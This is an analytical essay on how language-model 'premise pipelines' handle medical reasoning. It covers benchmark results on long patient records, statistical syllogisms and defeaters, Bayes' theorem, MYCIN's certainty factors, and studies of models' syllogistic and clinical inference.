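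They put each question to 17 models under three conditions. The model received either only the facts needed for the decision (in effect, a perfect set of minor premises), all the records from the same day, or the full record up to that point. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Deciding facts supplied | Same-day records | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
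| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.9 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| HealthGPT-Pro-8B | 73.5 | 58.1 | 61.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

All 17 models did worse with the full record than with only the deciding facts, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points and 14.5 on average. These are mostly small or inexpensive models, and Xiang and colleagues turned off extended thinking in the ones they ran themselves, so the strongest current models would probably score higher.

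Averaged over the 17 models, 27% of answers were wrong even when the deciding facts were supplied, compared with 41% when the full record was given. So about two thirds of the errors would have remained even if another system had extracted the patient facts perfectly. In those cases, the model may have lacked the rule or failed to apply it. Judging by the doctors' check, faults in the answer key can explain only a few of these errors.

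Models were also less accurate when the evidence was spread over time. When Xiang and colleagues grouped their rules by the evidence needed, average accuracy with the full record was 61% for rules that need a single obvious fact, 59% for those that combine several facts from around the same visit, and 54% for those that need evidence from across the record, such as a result from more than a week earlier. Every model did worse on the last group than on the first, though for a few the difference was under one percentage point. Rules that depend on a patient's history may also be harder to apply, so difficulty finding the evidence may not be the only cause.

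Longer records also lowered accuracy. To see why, Xiang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grade how well the written justifications used the evidence for the correct answer. The grades fell as the records grew. This is consistent with models overlooking facts in long records, although a justification doesn't reliably show what the model considered.

Three models, all with extra medical training, did worse with the full record than with the same-day records alone. Xiang and colleagues connect this with the models' smaller context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but that can't be the whole explanation, because the average record would have fitted comfortably into any of these windows. Two general models with windows of similar size, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-mini, also improved with the full record. Training on medical questions may teach a model rules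 without teaching it to search a patient's history.

How the model reads the record made some difference. Xiang and colleagues tried several methods with three Qwen3.5 models:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 59.6 | 30,951 |
| Search once and read the ten closest passages | 58.9 | 4,308 |
| Summarise the record week by week | 57.9 | 61,968 |
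| Work out what the decision requires, then search repeatedly | 64.2 | 35,786 |

The weekly summaries used the most tokens (words or parts of words) and did particularly badly when the evidence was spread over time, presumably because a detail that seems unimportant in week 12 drops out of the summary long before it matters. A single search did almost as well as reading everything and used about a seventh of the text.

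Repeated searching worked best. It resembles SR-FoT's order of work, in which the rule comes first and the fact second, so the result gives some support to that order over MedLA's approach of listing all the facts at the outset. But the gain was modest, since the same three models averaged about 75% when given the deciding facts, and searching recovered less than a third of what they had lost.

Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes also tended to cluster by patient, probably because some records are harder to read than others. Among 240 patients with two decisions in the test, it answered the second correctly 61.4% of the time if it had been right about the first, and 48.8% if it had been wrong. For Gemini-3-Flash, the difference was under one percentage point. A pipeline that stored its list of patient facts and reused it at the next visit would also carry over any false premise until someone removed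 it.

Xiang and colleagues discarded questions from this test if the record didn't contain the answer, so the scores don't measure whether a model would notice that a necessary fact is missing.

### False assumptions in the question

A pipeline that copies its minor premises from the question also copies the question's mistakes. Suppose a clinic gives the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to a woman who is ten weeks pregnant and not immune to rubella, then asks when she should have the next dose. The clinic is assuming that a next dose is appropriate, but doctors delay this vaccine until after the birth because it contains weakened live viruses.

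A premise pipeline could answer with a tidy syllogism:

1. The next dose of this vaccine can follow 28 days after the previous one.
2. This patient had a dose today.
3. So she can have the next dose in 28 days.

Line 1 matches the usual vaccination schedule, line 2 is true, and the conclusion follows, so a reader who checked each line against its source might approve all three. But the argument leaves out the rule that pregnant women should not receive this vaccine. MedLA's list of patient facts would probably include the pregnancy, since the premise agent is prompted to list every fact stated in the question. The pregnancy would have no effect unless the agent also listed that rule, and a question about timing makes the agent more likely to list rules about timing.

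SR-FoT is less likely to catch the mistake because it uses only one syllogism. If the model starts from the rule about intervals, the next question will be when the patient had her last dose, and the argument will leave out her pregnancy.

Multiple-choice questions make a false assumption harder to catch. If the four options are all dates, a system that works by elimination will choose a date. It can reject the assumption only if that is one of the options, or if its instructions allow it to refuse all four. Ordinary exam questions rarely contain a false assumption, so a high score on MedQA is little evidence that a pipeline would spot one. Patients and busy clinicians also put questions to these systems, and no examiner checks the wording of those questions first.

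A pipeline could guard against this by listing the question's assumptions as separate premises. A checker could then compare "A further dose is appropriate for this patient" with the patient's facts. The printed prompts for MedLA and SR-FoT don't include this step. It would fit naturally at the start of SR-FoT, where the model explains the question, but that prompt covers only what the question means and what information from the context is needed to answer it.

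### Where SR-FoT's wrong answers came from

Wan and colleagues, unusually, counted how many mistakes came from each stage of a premise pipeline. They took 50 wrong answers from each of three datasets and assigned each answer to a single stage. The datasets were ScienceQA (school science questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of general knowledge), and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage of text).

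| Source of the error | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major premise | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Question asking for the minor premise | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Minor premise | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Final reasoning | 9 | 16 | 16 |

Of the 150 errors, 109 arose before the final inference. Depending on the dataset, the major premise accounted for 20% to 30% of the errors and the minor premise for 20% to 48%. In BoolQ, the model's question was often about the wrong fact, so reading the passage more carefully would not have corrected the error.

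The error counts come from GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and none of the three datasets is medical. A current model would make fewer mistakes and might make them at different stages. The minor premise would also be harder to extract from clinical records than from a short passage.

Even for that model, the shares are a poor measure of how often the premises were false. SR-FoT answered 87.4% of the ScienceQA questions correctly, so bad major premises caused wrong answers to roughly 3 questions in every 100, and bad minor premises to roughly 6. The count leaves out false premises that still led to the right answer.

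Wan and colleagues made a separate check that could have caught those. They reviewed 50 randomly chosen cases per dataset, whether the answers were right or wrong, and called a case rigorous if every step was correct and followed from the last. On BoolQ, only 2 of SR-FoT's 50 cases failed. Correct steps that follow from one another shouldn't lead to a wrong answer, yet SR-FoT got 18.3% of BoolQ questions wrong. At that rate, a typical sample of 50 would contain about nine wrong answers, and a random sample would contain two or fewer about three times in a thousand. Errors in the BoolQ answer key could account for some of the gap, but it is more likely that the reviewers accepted some false premises.

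## What follows when medical rules have exceptions

A list of true premises may still fail to support its conclusion. For example, the rule from Peng and colleagues that high fever indicates infection is false if it covers every high fever. If it means only that most high fevers come from infection, it may be true, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular patient with a high fever has an infection, because that patient could be an exception.

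Philosophers call sentences of this kind, with no "all" or "most", generics. According to *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers use them to express default rules, which tolerate exceptions. A generic doesn't have to describe the majority. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true, although very few mosquitoes do. So readers can't tell from a major premise written this way how often it holds. MedLA's sample rules, that hypertension "raises the risk" of one condition and that a certain pain "is a sign of" another, also don't specify how often they hold.

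### Rules that usually hold

An inference from a rule that usually holds to a particular case is a statistical syllogism. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives its form roughly as follows: this is an A, and an A is very likely to be a B, so (subject to revision) this is a B. Here is one about kidneys:

1. Most people with an eGFR of 50 have poor kidney function.
2. This man's eGFR is 50.
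3. So, presumably, this man has poor kidney function.

Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, which comes from muscle. If the man is a bodybuilder, his muscles may produce enough creatinine to make healthy kidneys look weak. The conclusion then loses most of its support, even though lines 1 and 2 are still true.

A further fact that cancels a conclusion in this way is called a defeater. The bodybuilding is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, because it makes the reading an unreliable sign of kidney function without showing that the kidneys are healthy. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion itself is false, such as a normal result from a second test using cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on muscle.

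A valid deduction has no defeaters, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject at least one premise. Adding premises never removes a conclusion, a property logicians call monotonicity. MedLA's discussion rounds seem to depend on this property, since the system locks every node rated high or medium and reopens only the low ones. It is safe to lock a sound deduction but not the argument about the bodybuilder's kidneys, because an agent might bring up his muscle mass in a later round.

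One remedy would be to write the exceptions into the rule. The rule would then cover people with an eGFR of 50 who aren't bodybuilders, don't take the antibiotic trimethoprim (which raises creatinine without harming filtration), haven't just eaten a lot of cooked meat, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* says this is impractical for laws of nature because the rules become unwieldy and nobody knows all the exceptions. Both problems also arise in medicine.

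*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a logical representation of long guideline texts to help them apply rules that have exceptions. It outperformed the strongest alternative by up to 13.2% on questions about implication and 10.2% on negation, but only 5.5% on reasoning with exceptions.

### Choosing the group

The conclusion of a statistical syllogism also depends on which group the writer assigns the patient to. Suppose that 60% of emergency patients whose chest pain spreads to the left arm are having a heart attack, compared with 5% of those under 30 and 30% of those under 30 who have taken cocaine (these figures are invented). A 28-year-old with this pain who has taken cocaine belongs to all three groups. A model could truthfully write "most patients with this pain are having a heart attack" or "most patients under 30 with this pain are not", and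 draw opposite conclusions.

A patient belongs to many groups with different statistics, and choosing which group to use is called the reference class problem. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. But narrower groups contain fewer past patients, and eventually the only member left is the patient. When a premise pipeline writes "most patients with…", it chooses a group, often without any figures, and a model already likely to give a particular answer can choose a group that supports it.

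Eliminating options because they are probably wrong can eliminate the correct one too. MedXpertQA's text questions have ten options. If all ten look equally likely, each has a 90% chance of being wrong, so a statistical syllogism would eliminate them all. Pollock discusses the same puzzle with a lottery of a million tickets. He argues that we should conclude only that each ticket is very unlikely to win, not that it will lose. MedLA's prompt partly avoids this problem because it asks for the least likely option, which requires comparing the options with each other.

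### From a finding back to a disease

Diagnosis runs from findings to a disease, and it is tempting to get there by reading a textbook's description of the disease backwards:

1. Sepsis causes fast breathing.
2. This patient is breathing fast.
3. So this patient has sepsis.

Inferring sepsis from fast breathing would be invalid even if every patient with sepsis breathed fast, because the patient may be breathing fast for another reason, such as recent exercise. In symbols, D → F and F do not imply D.

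Peng and colleagues' example of abduction shows how easy it is to get the direction of an inference wrong. From the rule that high fever indicates infection and the result that a patient is infected, they infer that the patient likely has a fever. They present this as the pattern of diagnosis, but it predicts a symptom from a disease, while a diagnosis would infer the infection from the fever.

How strongly a finding supports a disease is a question for Bayes' theorem, which combines three numbers. Suppose a disease affects 2% of the patients at a clinic. A certain finding appears in 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and in 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). Writing D for the disease and F for the finding,

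P(D | F) = P(F | D) P(D) / [P(F | D) P(D) + P(F | ¬D) P(¬D)]

= (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

Among 1,000 patients, 20 would have the disease, and 18 of those 20 would show the finding. Of the 980 without the disease, 98 would show it too. So only 18 of the 116 patients with the finding would have the disease.

In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the same finding would raise the probability to 79%. The premise "this disease causes this finding in most patients" is equally true in both clinics, but it gives only the sensitivity. A pipeline that records only this premise omits how common the disease is in each clinic, which accounts for the difference between 16% and 79%.

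### How doubt adds up

Suppose now that every inference really is valid and only the premises are in doubt. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false, and give a simple limit on how much of it a conclusion can inherit:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this 1966 result to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, though it is usually named after Ernest Adams.

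If a logic tree rests on eight premises, each 95% certain, its conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 60% likely, because the eight uncertainties of 5% add up to 40%. That worst case occurs when no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. If the premises are independent, all eight are true with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The conclusion may be more likely than that, since a false premise can still lead to a true answer. To guarantee that the conclusion is at least 95% likely, each of the eight premises would have to be about 99.4% certain. A reader who checks each premise separately and finds it "almost certainly right" can easily miss how much the uncertainty adds up.

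The sum leaves out premises that the conclusion doesn't need. For example, a wrong age for MedLA's chest-pain patient wouldn't affect conclusions drawn from the two sample rules. Premises that back each other up count for less. Metformin is contraindicated when eGFR is below 30 and also in metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Suppose a patient seems to have both problems, and there is 5% doubt about each but none about the rules. Since either problem is enough to rule out metformin, a refined version of the theorem gives each fact half weight, and the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 5% instead of 10%. If the two facts are independent, it can't exceed 0.25%.

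The theorem doesn't cover chains of "most" rules, because those aren't valid. "Most A are B" and "most B are C" do not give "most A are C". All men with breast cancer are people with breast cancer, and most people with breast cancer are women, but no man with breast cancer is a woman. What a chain needs is the share of C among those who are both A and B:

P(C | A) ≥ P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If both numbers on the right are 90%, at least 81% of A are C. With four such links, the figure falls to 66%.

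Logic trees are prone to this mistake because a node passes on only its conclusion. If one syllogism concludes that the patient has breast cancer, the next can apply a rule about breast-cancer patients without using the fact that this patient is a man. The rule and the patient's sex may both be in the premise list, but the form of a syllogism doesn't require the model to consider them together.

### Where the objection is weaker

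Adding premises can reduce doubt when they are separate findings that each support the same diagnosis, unlike the eight premises above, which were all parts of one argument. In the clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, the odds of disease start at 2 to 98. A finding that is nine times as common in patients with the disease (90% against 10%) multiplies those odds by nine. One such finding raises the probability of disease to 16%, two raise it to 62% and three raise it to 94%.

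This works only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. A high temperature at noon and another at one o'clock are nearly the same evidence. A pipeline that lists both as minor premises and counts them as separate support will produce overconfident answers.

Other rules fit deduction well because somebody decided on them. If a drug trial admits only patients aged 18 to 75, an 80-year-old is ineligible unless the organisers change the rule, whatever else is true of her. Many contraindications work the same way, at least as statements of what the drug's label rules out. So do scoring systems such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point for being aged 65 to 74 and one for hypertension, so we can deduce that a 65-year-old man with hypertension and no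 other risk factors scores 2. Going from that score to his chance of having a stroke is a statistical inference.

Language models can learn rules with exceptions. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that specially trained models made nearly perfect deductions about three numerical scores from intensive care, but warns that the results don't extend to guidelines in general. The exceptions it used were hand-picked or synthetic, and it left finding new ones to future work.

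A writer can also put the uncertainty in the rule's conclusion. One rule in Sim and Chen's review is that if pressure in the skull is high and a doctor has ruled out bleeding, then "suspect ischaemic stroke". This advice can be right for every such patient, including those who turn out not to have had a stroke. The NICE rules that end in "offer a CT scan" work the same way. Such rules are useful on a ward, where the next step is often a test, but less useful in an exam that asks for the most likely diagnosis, because a model may have good reason to suspect three of the four options.

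### Formats that carry uncertainty

Researchers noticed the limits of plain deduction long before language models. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) combined symbolic logic with probability and value theory. Logic narrows the diagnoses to those consistent with the findings, which is the only step a syllogism covers. Probability then ranks the remaining diagnoses, and value theory weighs the benefits and harms of treating each.

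MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, put numbers on its rules. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, its developers recall that the doctors who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". They gave most rules a certainty factor, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Along a chain, the factors multiply: links of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 come to just under 0.2, which MYCIN treated as too weak to act on. When two rules with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, the program combines them as

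X + Y(1 − X)

Two rules at 0.4 therefore give 0.64. The total approaches 1 quickly as rules are added, even when each rule is weak. Ten rules at 0.3 give 0.97, which is reasonable only if each rule adds new evidence.

The factors also mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how dangerous it would be to miss. The rule about *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, for example, had extra weight because missing this bacterium could be fatal. Suppes, who was on the thesis committee of MYCIN's main developer, Edward Shortliffe, pressed him to relate the factors to ordinary probability. The resulting definitions made it easier for critics to see where the factors differed from probabilities.

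The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors had little effect on the treatments it recommended. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the factors to coarser scales. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, the treatment changed in just three cases, although the list of organisms changed in nine. One antibiotic often covers many organisms, so MYCIN could recommend the right drug even when it was wrong about the cause. Its developers conceded that they would have had reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, which is the kind of choice most medical benchmarks require.

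Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later recommended belief networks, which follow probability theory and overcome many of these limitations. A belief network is a diagram of conditions and findings with probabilities attached to the links. It can represent two findings as sharing a cause, so that the second adds less evidence than the first.

Toulmin's scheme expresses doubt in words instead. *Evaluating Arguments Based On Toulmin's Scheme* reproduces his best-known example: Harry was born in Bermuda, so, presumably, he is a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American. "Presumably" is the qualifier, and the "unless" clause is the rebuttal. The argument about the bodybuilder can take the same form. His eGFR is 50, so, presumably, his kidneys work poorly, unless he is unusually muscular.

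*GroundWork* (2026) points out that separating the parts lets a reader accept the evidence and question the rule, or add an exception, without rejecting the whole argument. *From Answers to Arguments* uses the rebuttal for competing diagnoses in its medical version, so an exception such as large muscles has to go into the qualifier, which covers both the degree of certainty and the conditions under which the diagnosis holds. Neither version assigns a probability to "presumably", which could mean 60% or 95%.

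The system in *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* uses both numbers and exceptions. One example is a 58-year-old smoker with chest heaviness when he climbs stairs and a normal troponin. The weights on his findings lie between 0 and 1 and depend partly on words such as "mild". Rules then produce a score ρ for each disease, and the system combines it with the disease's prevalence π among people of the same age, sex and region:

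P(d | findings) = ρ_d π_d / Σ ρ_d′ π_d′

For this man, it gives stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) a score of 0.72, pain from outside the heart a score of 0.18 and a heart attack a score of 0.10. If a cardiologist finds the pain atypical and lowers its weight, the score for angina drops to 0.55.

The formula looks like Bayes' theorem, but ρ measures how well the findings fit a rule, not the probability of the findings given the disease. "Mild breathlessness" may fit a rule only partly, even when the patient certainly has it. The result is a ranking score that need not match how often the diagnosis is right.

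The exception in the angina rule also causes trouble when a test result is missing. The rule requires that troponin is *not* elevated, and in Prolog, the language it is written in, "not" means that the program can't prove the statement. If nobody measured the patient's troponin, the program can't prove that it is elevated, so it still concludes that the patient has stable angina. Treating whatever the record leaves out as false is called a closed-world assumption, and it is risky for a patient with chest pain, though convenient for something like an airline timetable.

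On a set of synthetic patient descriptions, adding weights and prevalence to plain rules raised the accuracy of the system's first choice from 37.4% to 44.8%, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o alone. The system was also right more often than GPT-4o on hospital records (57.2% to 53.3%), but less often on questions that patients had sent to doctors online (47.0% to 49.9%), even after unsuitable cases were removed. The paper describes the system's confidence scores as calibrated, but it reports no test of whether diagnoses with a score of 0.72 are right about 72% of the time.

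## Whether models draw the right conclusion from premises they know

In most premise pipelines, the language model combines the rule with the patient fact, so it can still give a wrong answer when both are correct. In tests of this step, the best recent models make almost no mistakes on bare syllogisms, but results on clinical questions look much worse and are harder to interpret.

### Bare syllogisms

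*SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models can judge if a conclusion follows from biomedical premises. It expanded seven forms of argument to 28 variants by adding negations and compound conditions, and filled them with genes and the biological pathways they belong to. In the simplest form, the premises are that every gene in one pathway is also in a larger one and that a particular gene is in the smaller pathway. The conclusion is that this gene is in the larger pathway. Guessing would score 50%.

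Without worked examples in the prompt, the best of eight open models scored 64%, and three others scored between 42% and 52%. The remaining four scored 11% or less, mainly because they returned nothing or ignored the required answer format. Average accuracy ranged from 70% on the simplest argument form to 23% on disjunctive syllogism, which infers one alternative by ruling out the other. MedLA reasons similarly when it eliminates answer options. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

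In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 later models. They wrote 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Six models judged more than 95% of the arguments correctly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a backbone that Ma and colleagues used for MedLA, scored 64.3%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.8%.

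Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference to their overall accuracy. Out of 6,720 answers, it corrected 374 and turned 389 from right to wrong. However, the prompt still required a one-word reply, so many of the models had no room to write out the steps.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested whether language models accept a kind of inference that logicians disagree about. An example is inferring from "all unicorns are mammals" that some unicorns are mammals. This is valid in traditional logic, which assumes that unicorns exist, but not in modern logic. Nine of the 24 forms of syllogism accepted in traditional logic depend on this kind of assumption. GPT-5 accepted the other 15 forms and rejected those nine in all 9,600 test items, in both English and Chinese.

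Other strong models were less consistent. On English items, Gemini 3 Pro matched modern logic 99% of the time when the subject exists, but only 64% when it doesn't. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 93% to 78%. Either standard is defensible, but a model should apply the same one whether or not the subject exists. This inconsistency should rarely matter in a premise pipeline, because the minor premise is about a real patient.

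Every item in this test is valid by at least one of the two standards, so a model that always answers "valid" gets a perfect score for traditional logic. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the comparison, answered "valid" almost every time. The test therefore can't show whether a model would reject a plain fallacy, such as inferring sepsis from fast breathing. The syllogisms that Poddar and colleagues wrote do include such fallacies.

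### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

People often accept a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, things with an engine need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. They measured this belief bias in language models by comparing accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. On average, models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when the two agreed.

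That average is hard to trust. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and by their totals, 58 of the 76 valid syllogisms had "unbelievable" conclusions. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, an apparent bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest measured bias, 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so its score probably reflects a tendency to answer "incorrect" more than any effect of content.

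The results for the strongest models are easier to interpret because they did not accept or reject arguments indiscriminately. The gap was under two points for the top four models.

In medicine, it is useful to be somewhat skeptical of unbelievable conclusions. If a valid argument ends in something absurd, at least one of its premises must be false, and a doctor would check them. The danger for a pipeline is that a weak model will accept a familiar diagnosis that the listed premises don't support.

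### A large gap between recognising a rule and using it

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025), which pairs each clinical inference with a check on the medical knowledge it requires. In the main task, the model reads a short premise about a patient or a trial and labels a statement as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral. Separately, the model marks two further statements about the same case, called probes, as true or false. One probe gives the relevant medical point correctly and the other gets it wrong.

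Jullien and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on four families of task with ten items each. They ran each model ten times on every item, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows average accuracy over all six models and both prompts.

| Family | Example | Task accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a cream, with no comparison group. Did the cream speed up healing? | 46 | 93 |
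| Compositional grounding (drug, dose, diagnosis and schedule together) | A woman with an eGFR of 25 takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Will this improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys? | 5 | 96 |
| Epistemic verification | A woman has fever, flank pain, pain on urination and *E. coli* in her urine, but her doctor suggests a pulled muscle. Does she have a urinary tract infection? | 24 | 93 |
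| Risk state abstraction | In a trial, 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had a heart attack. Was the pain the greatest risk? | 9 | 86 |

Jullien and colleagues report overall averages of 91.8% for the probes, 25% for the tasks and 4% for compositional grounding. Averaging the scores they list for each model instead gives 21% for the tasks and 5% for compositional grounding. Step-by-step reasoning raised task accuracy by only three points.

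In the metformin item, for example, a model answers "true" and explains the guideline when asked whether metformin at this dose is contraindicated because severe kidney impairment raises the risk of lactic acidosis. On the main task, one response applied the same rule and chose "contradiction". Another never mentioned the patient's kidneys, stated that metformin is not known for protecting kidneys, and chose "neutral".

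On average, 87% of a model's responses to an item gave the same label, so most of the errors were not random. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models hold the relevant facts but lack the internal structure to combine them, and use shortcuts instead, such as taking a percentage as proof that a treatment works or trusting the doctor's opinion over the laboratory result.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

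With three possible labels, random guessing would score about 33%. No model beat that on three of the four families, and o3 never matched the answer key in 200 attempts at compositional grounding. A model that merely reasoned badly should match the key some of the time, so o3's score of zero is a reason to check the key for errors.

Jullien and colleagues formally define a contradiction as requiring the statement to be false in every situation where the premise is true. In the metformin item, the drug can still lower blood sugar in someone with an eGFR of 25, although doctors avoid it in such patients because it is dangerous. "Neutral" is therefore at least a defensible answer under that definition, and a model could choose it while knowing that nobody should prescribe the drug to such a patient.

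For the causal attribution items, the template lists "contradiction" as the right label, but the discussion of the results treats "neutral" as right. "Neutral" makes more sense, because a trial with no comparison group can't show whether the cream worked.

Strict labels also fit clinical reasoning badly because so little of it is deductive. One item describes a man who has had a blocked, crusty nose, fatigue and aching muscles for months. In the answer key, these findings entail that he needs urgent evaluation, because they suggest a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. That is good medical advice, but it doesn't strictly follow, because the findings could have other explanations.

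The probes are also easier than the tasks for a reason unrelated to inference. A probe states the medical rule outright, and its prompt tells the model to use established medical knowledge, whereas the main prompt asks only how the statement relates to the premise. So the probes measure whether a model recognises a rule it is given, while the task requires it to think of the rule unaided. A premise pipeline is meant to close this gap by having the model write down the rule first. Jullien and colleagues didn't test that, which would require adding the rule to the main prompt and seeing whether the labels changed.

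The sample is also small. The ten responses to each item mostly repeat each other, so each family's score is based on little more than ten cases. All six models are now several generations old.

Some of the errors would be errors under any reasonable answer key. In one response to the urine infection item, the model accepted that the test results strongly supported an infection, then chose "contradiction" because the doctor had suggested something else. In some responses to the injection item, models treated the most frequent side effect as the greatest risk. Jullien and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by harm. Injection-site pain was about 6.7 times as common as a heart attack, so the heart attack is the greater risk if it is more than about 6.7 times as harmful as the pain. The models readily agreed with this point when a probe stated it.

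### Whether knowledge or inference limits accuracy

A study from the same year points the other way. In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025), researchers at UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University split models' written reasoning into steps and gave it two scores. The knowledge index is the share of steps whose medical content agrees with passages from textbooks. Information gain measures how much each step helps to predict the correct answer:

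ΔI = (1/t) Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Here t is the number of steps, and PPLᵢ is the perplexity of the correct answer after step i. Perplexity is high when a separate language model, given the question and the steps so far, assigns the correct answer a low probability. A step that raises this probability therefore has a positive gain.

The knowledge index correlated more strongly with accuracy than information gain did. Using average scores over five medical benchmarks, its correlation was 0.998, about 0.3 higher than that of information gain. It also had the higher correlation on four of the five individual benchmarks. On MedQA and MedXpertQA, both correlations were above 0.9, so they differed by less than 0.1.

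These figures come from a few versions of two related 7-billion-parameter models, and the main comparison includes only four versions. A correlation over so few points can be very high by chance. The same model, GPT-4o, also divided the reasoning into steps and judged the facts in them.

A larger problem is that information gain doesn't measure whether a step follows from earlier ones. For a patient whose eGFR is 25, the false metformin cut-off of 60 makes the correct answer more predictable, so its gain is positive. The researchers acknowledge that a step can have a positive gain while relying on wrong facts. Their result shows that models with more accurate medical content get more answers right, but it can't show that invalid inference is rare.

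The two studies also define knowledge differently. Jullien and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise a correct statement, while the knowledge index covers only what the model brings up by itself, so a model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??*, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised a model's knowledge index from 49.7 to 60.2. The rewards contained no medical explanations, so the researchers think the model learned to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false facts. If so, the model already had much of the knowledge behind its higher score but had not been using it.

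An example in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacked a premise or drew the wrong conclusion from premises it knew. A 22-year-old man has swollen lips and a swollen tongue after a football hit him in the face. He has had similar episodes before and has no rash. A doctor would suspect hereditary angioedema, an inherited lack of a protein that limits swelling, and choose fresh frozen plasma, which replaces the protein. Llama 3.3 70B identified the swelling as angioedema and wrote that plasma can help in the hereditary form, but it chose epinephrine, the treatment for a severe allergic reaction.

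The model had most of the rule and all the recorded facts, but it lacked the minor premise that this man's angioedema is hereditary. The case history doesn't state that premise, so the model has to infer it abductively before using it in the deduction about treatment. Whether to call this a failure of knowledge or of reasoning is mostly a matter of terminology.

Merenda and colleagues also sorted 150 questions by the type of reasoning they require. Only o3 scored above 50% on three of the four types, and every model did poorly on the induction questions. But most of the 150 questions came from a collection of questions that most earlier systems had got wrong, so low scores were likely. All 50 induction questions came from one dataset about research abstracts, so the models may have had trouble with that dataset rather than with induction itself.

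### Recall and case questions in prenatal diagnosis

In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with two doctors on 125 questions from China's qualifying exam for prenatal ultrasound screening. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the five question types.

| Test-taker | Factual recall (21 questions) | Case vignettes (20) | Sequential cases (47) |
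|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 90 | 60 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| Grok-4 | 95 | 70 | 96 |
| Attending physician | 90 | 65 | 77 |
| Chief physician | 90 | 95 | 94 |

All five did equally well on recall, but the chief physician did far better on the vignettes. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models reason like apprentices despite having a specialist's knowledge.

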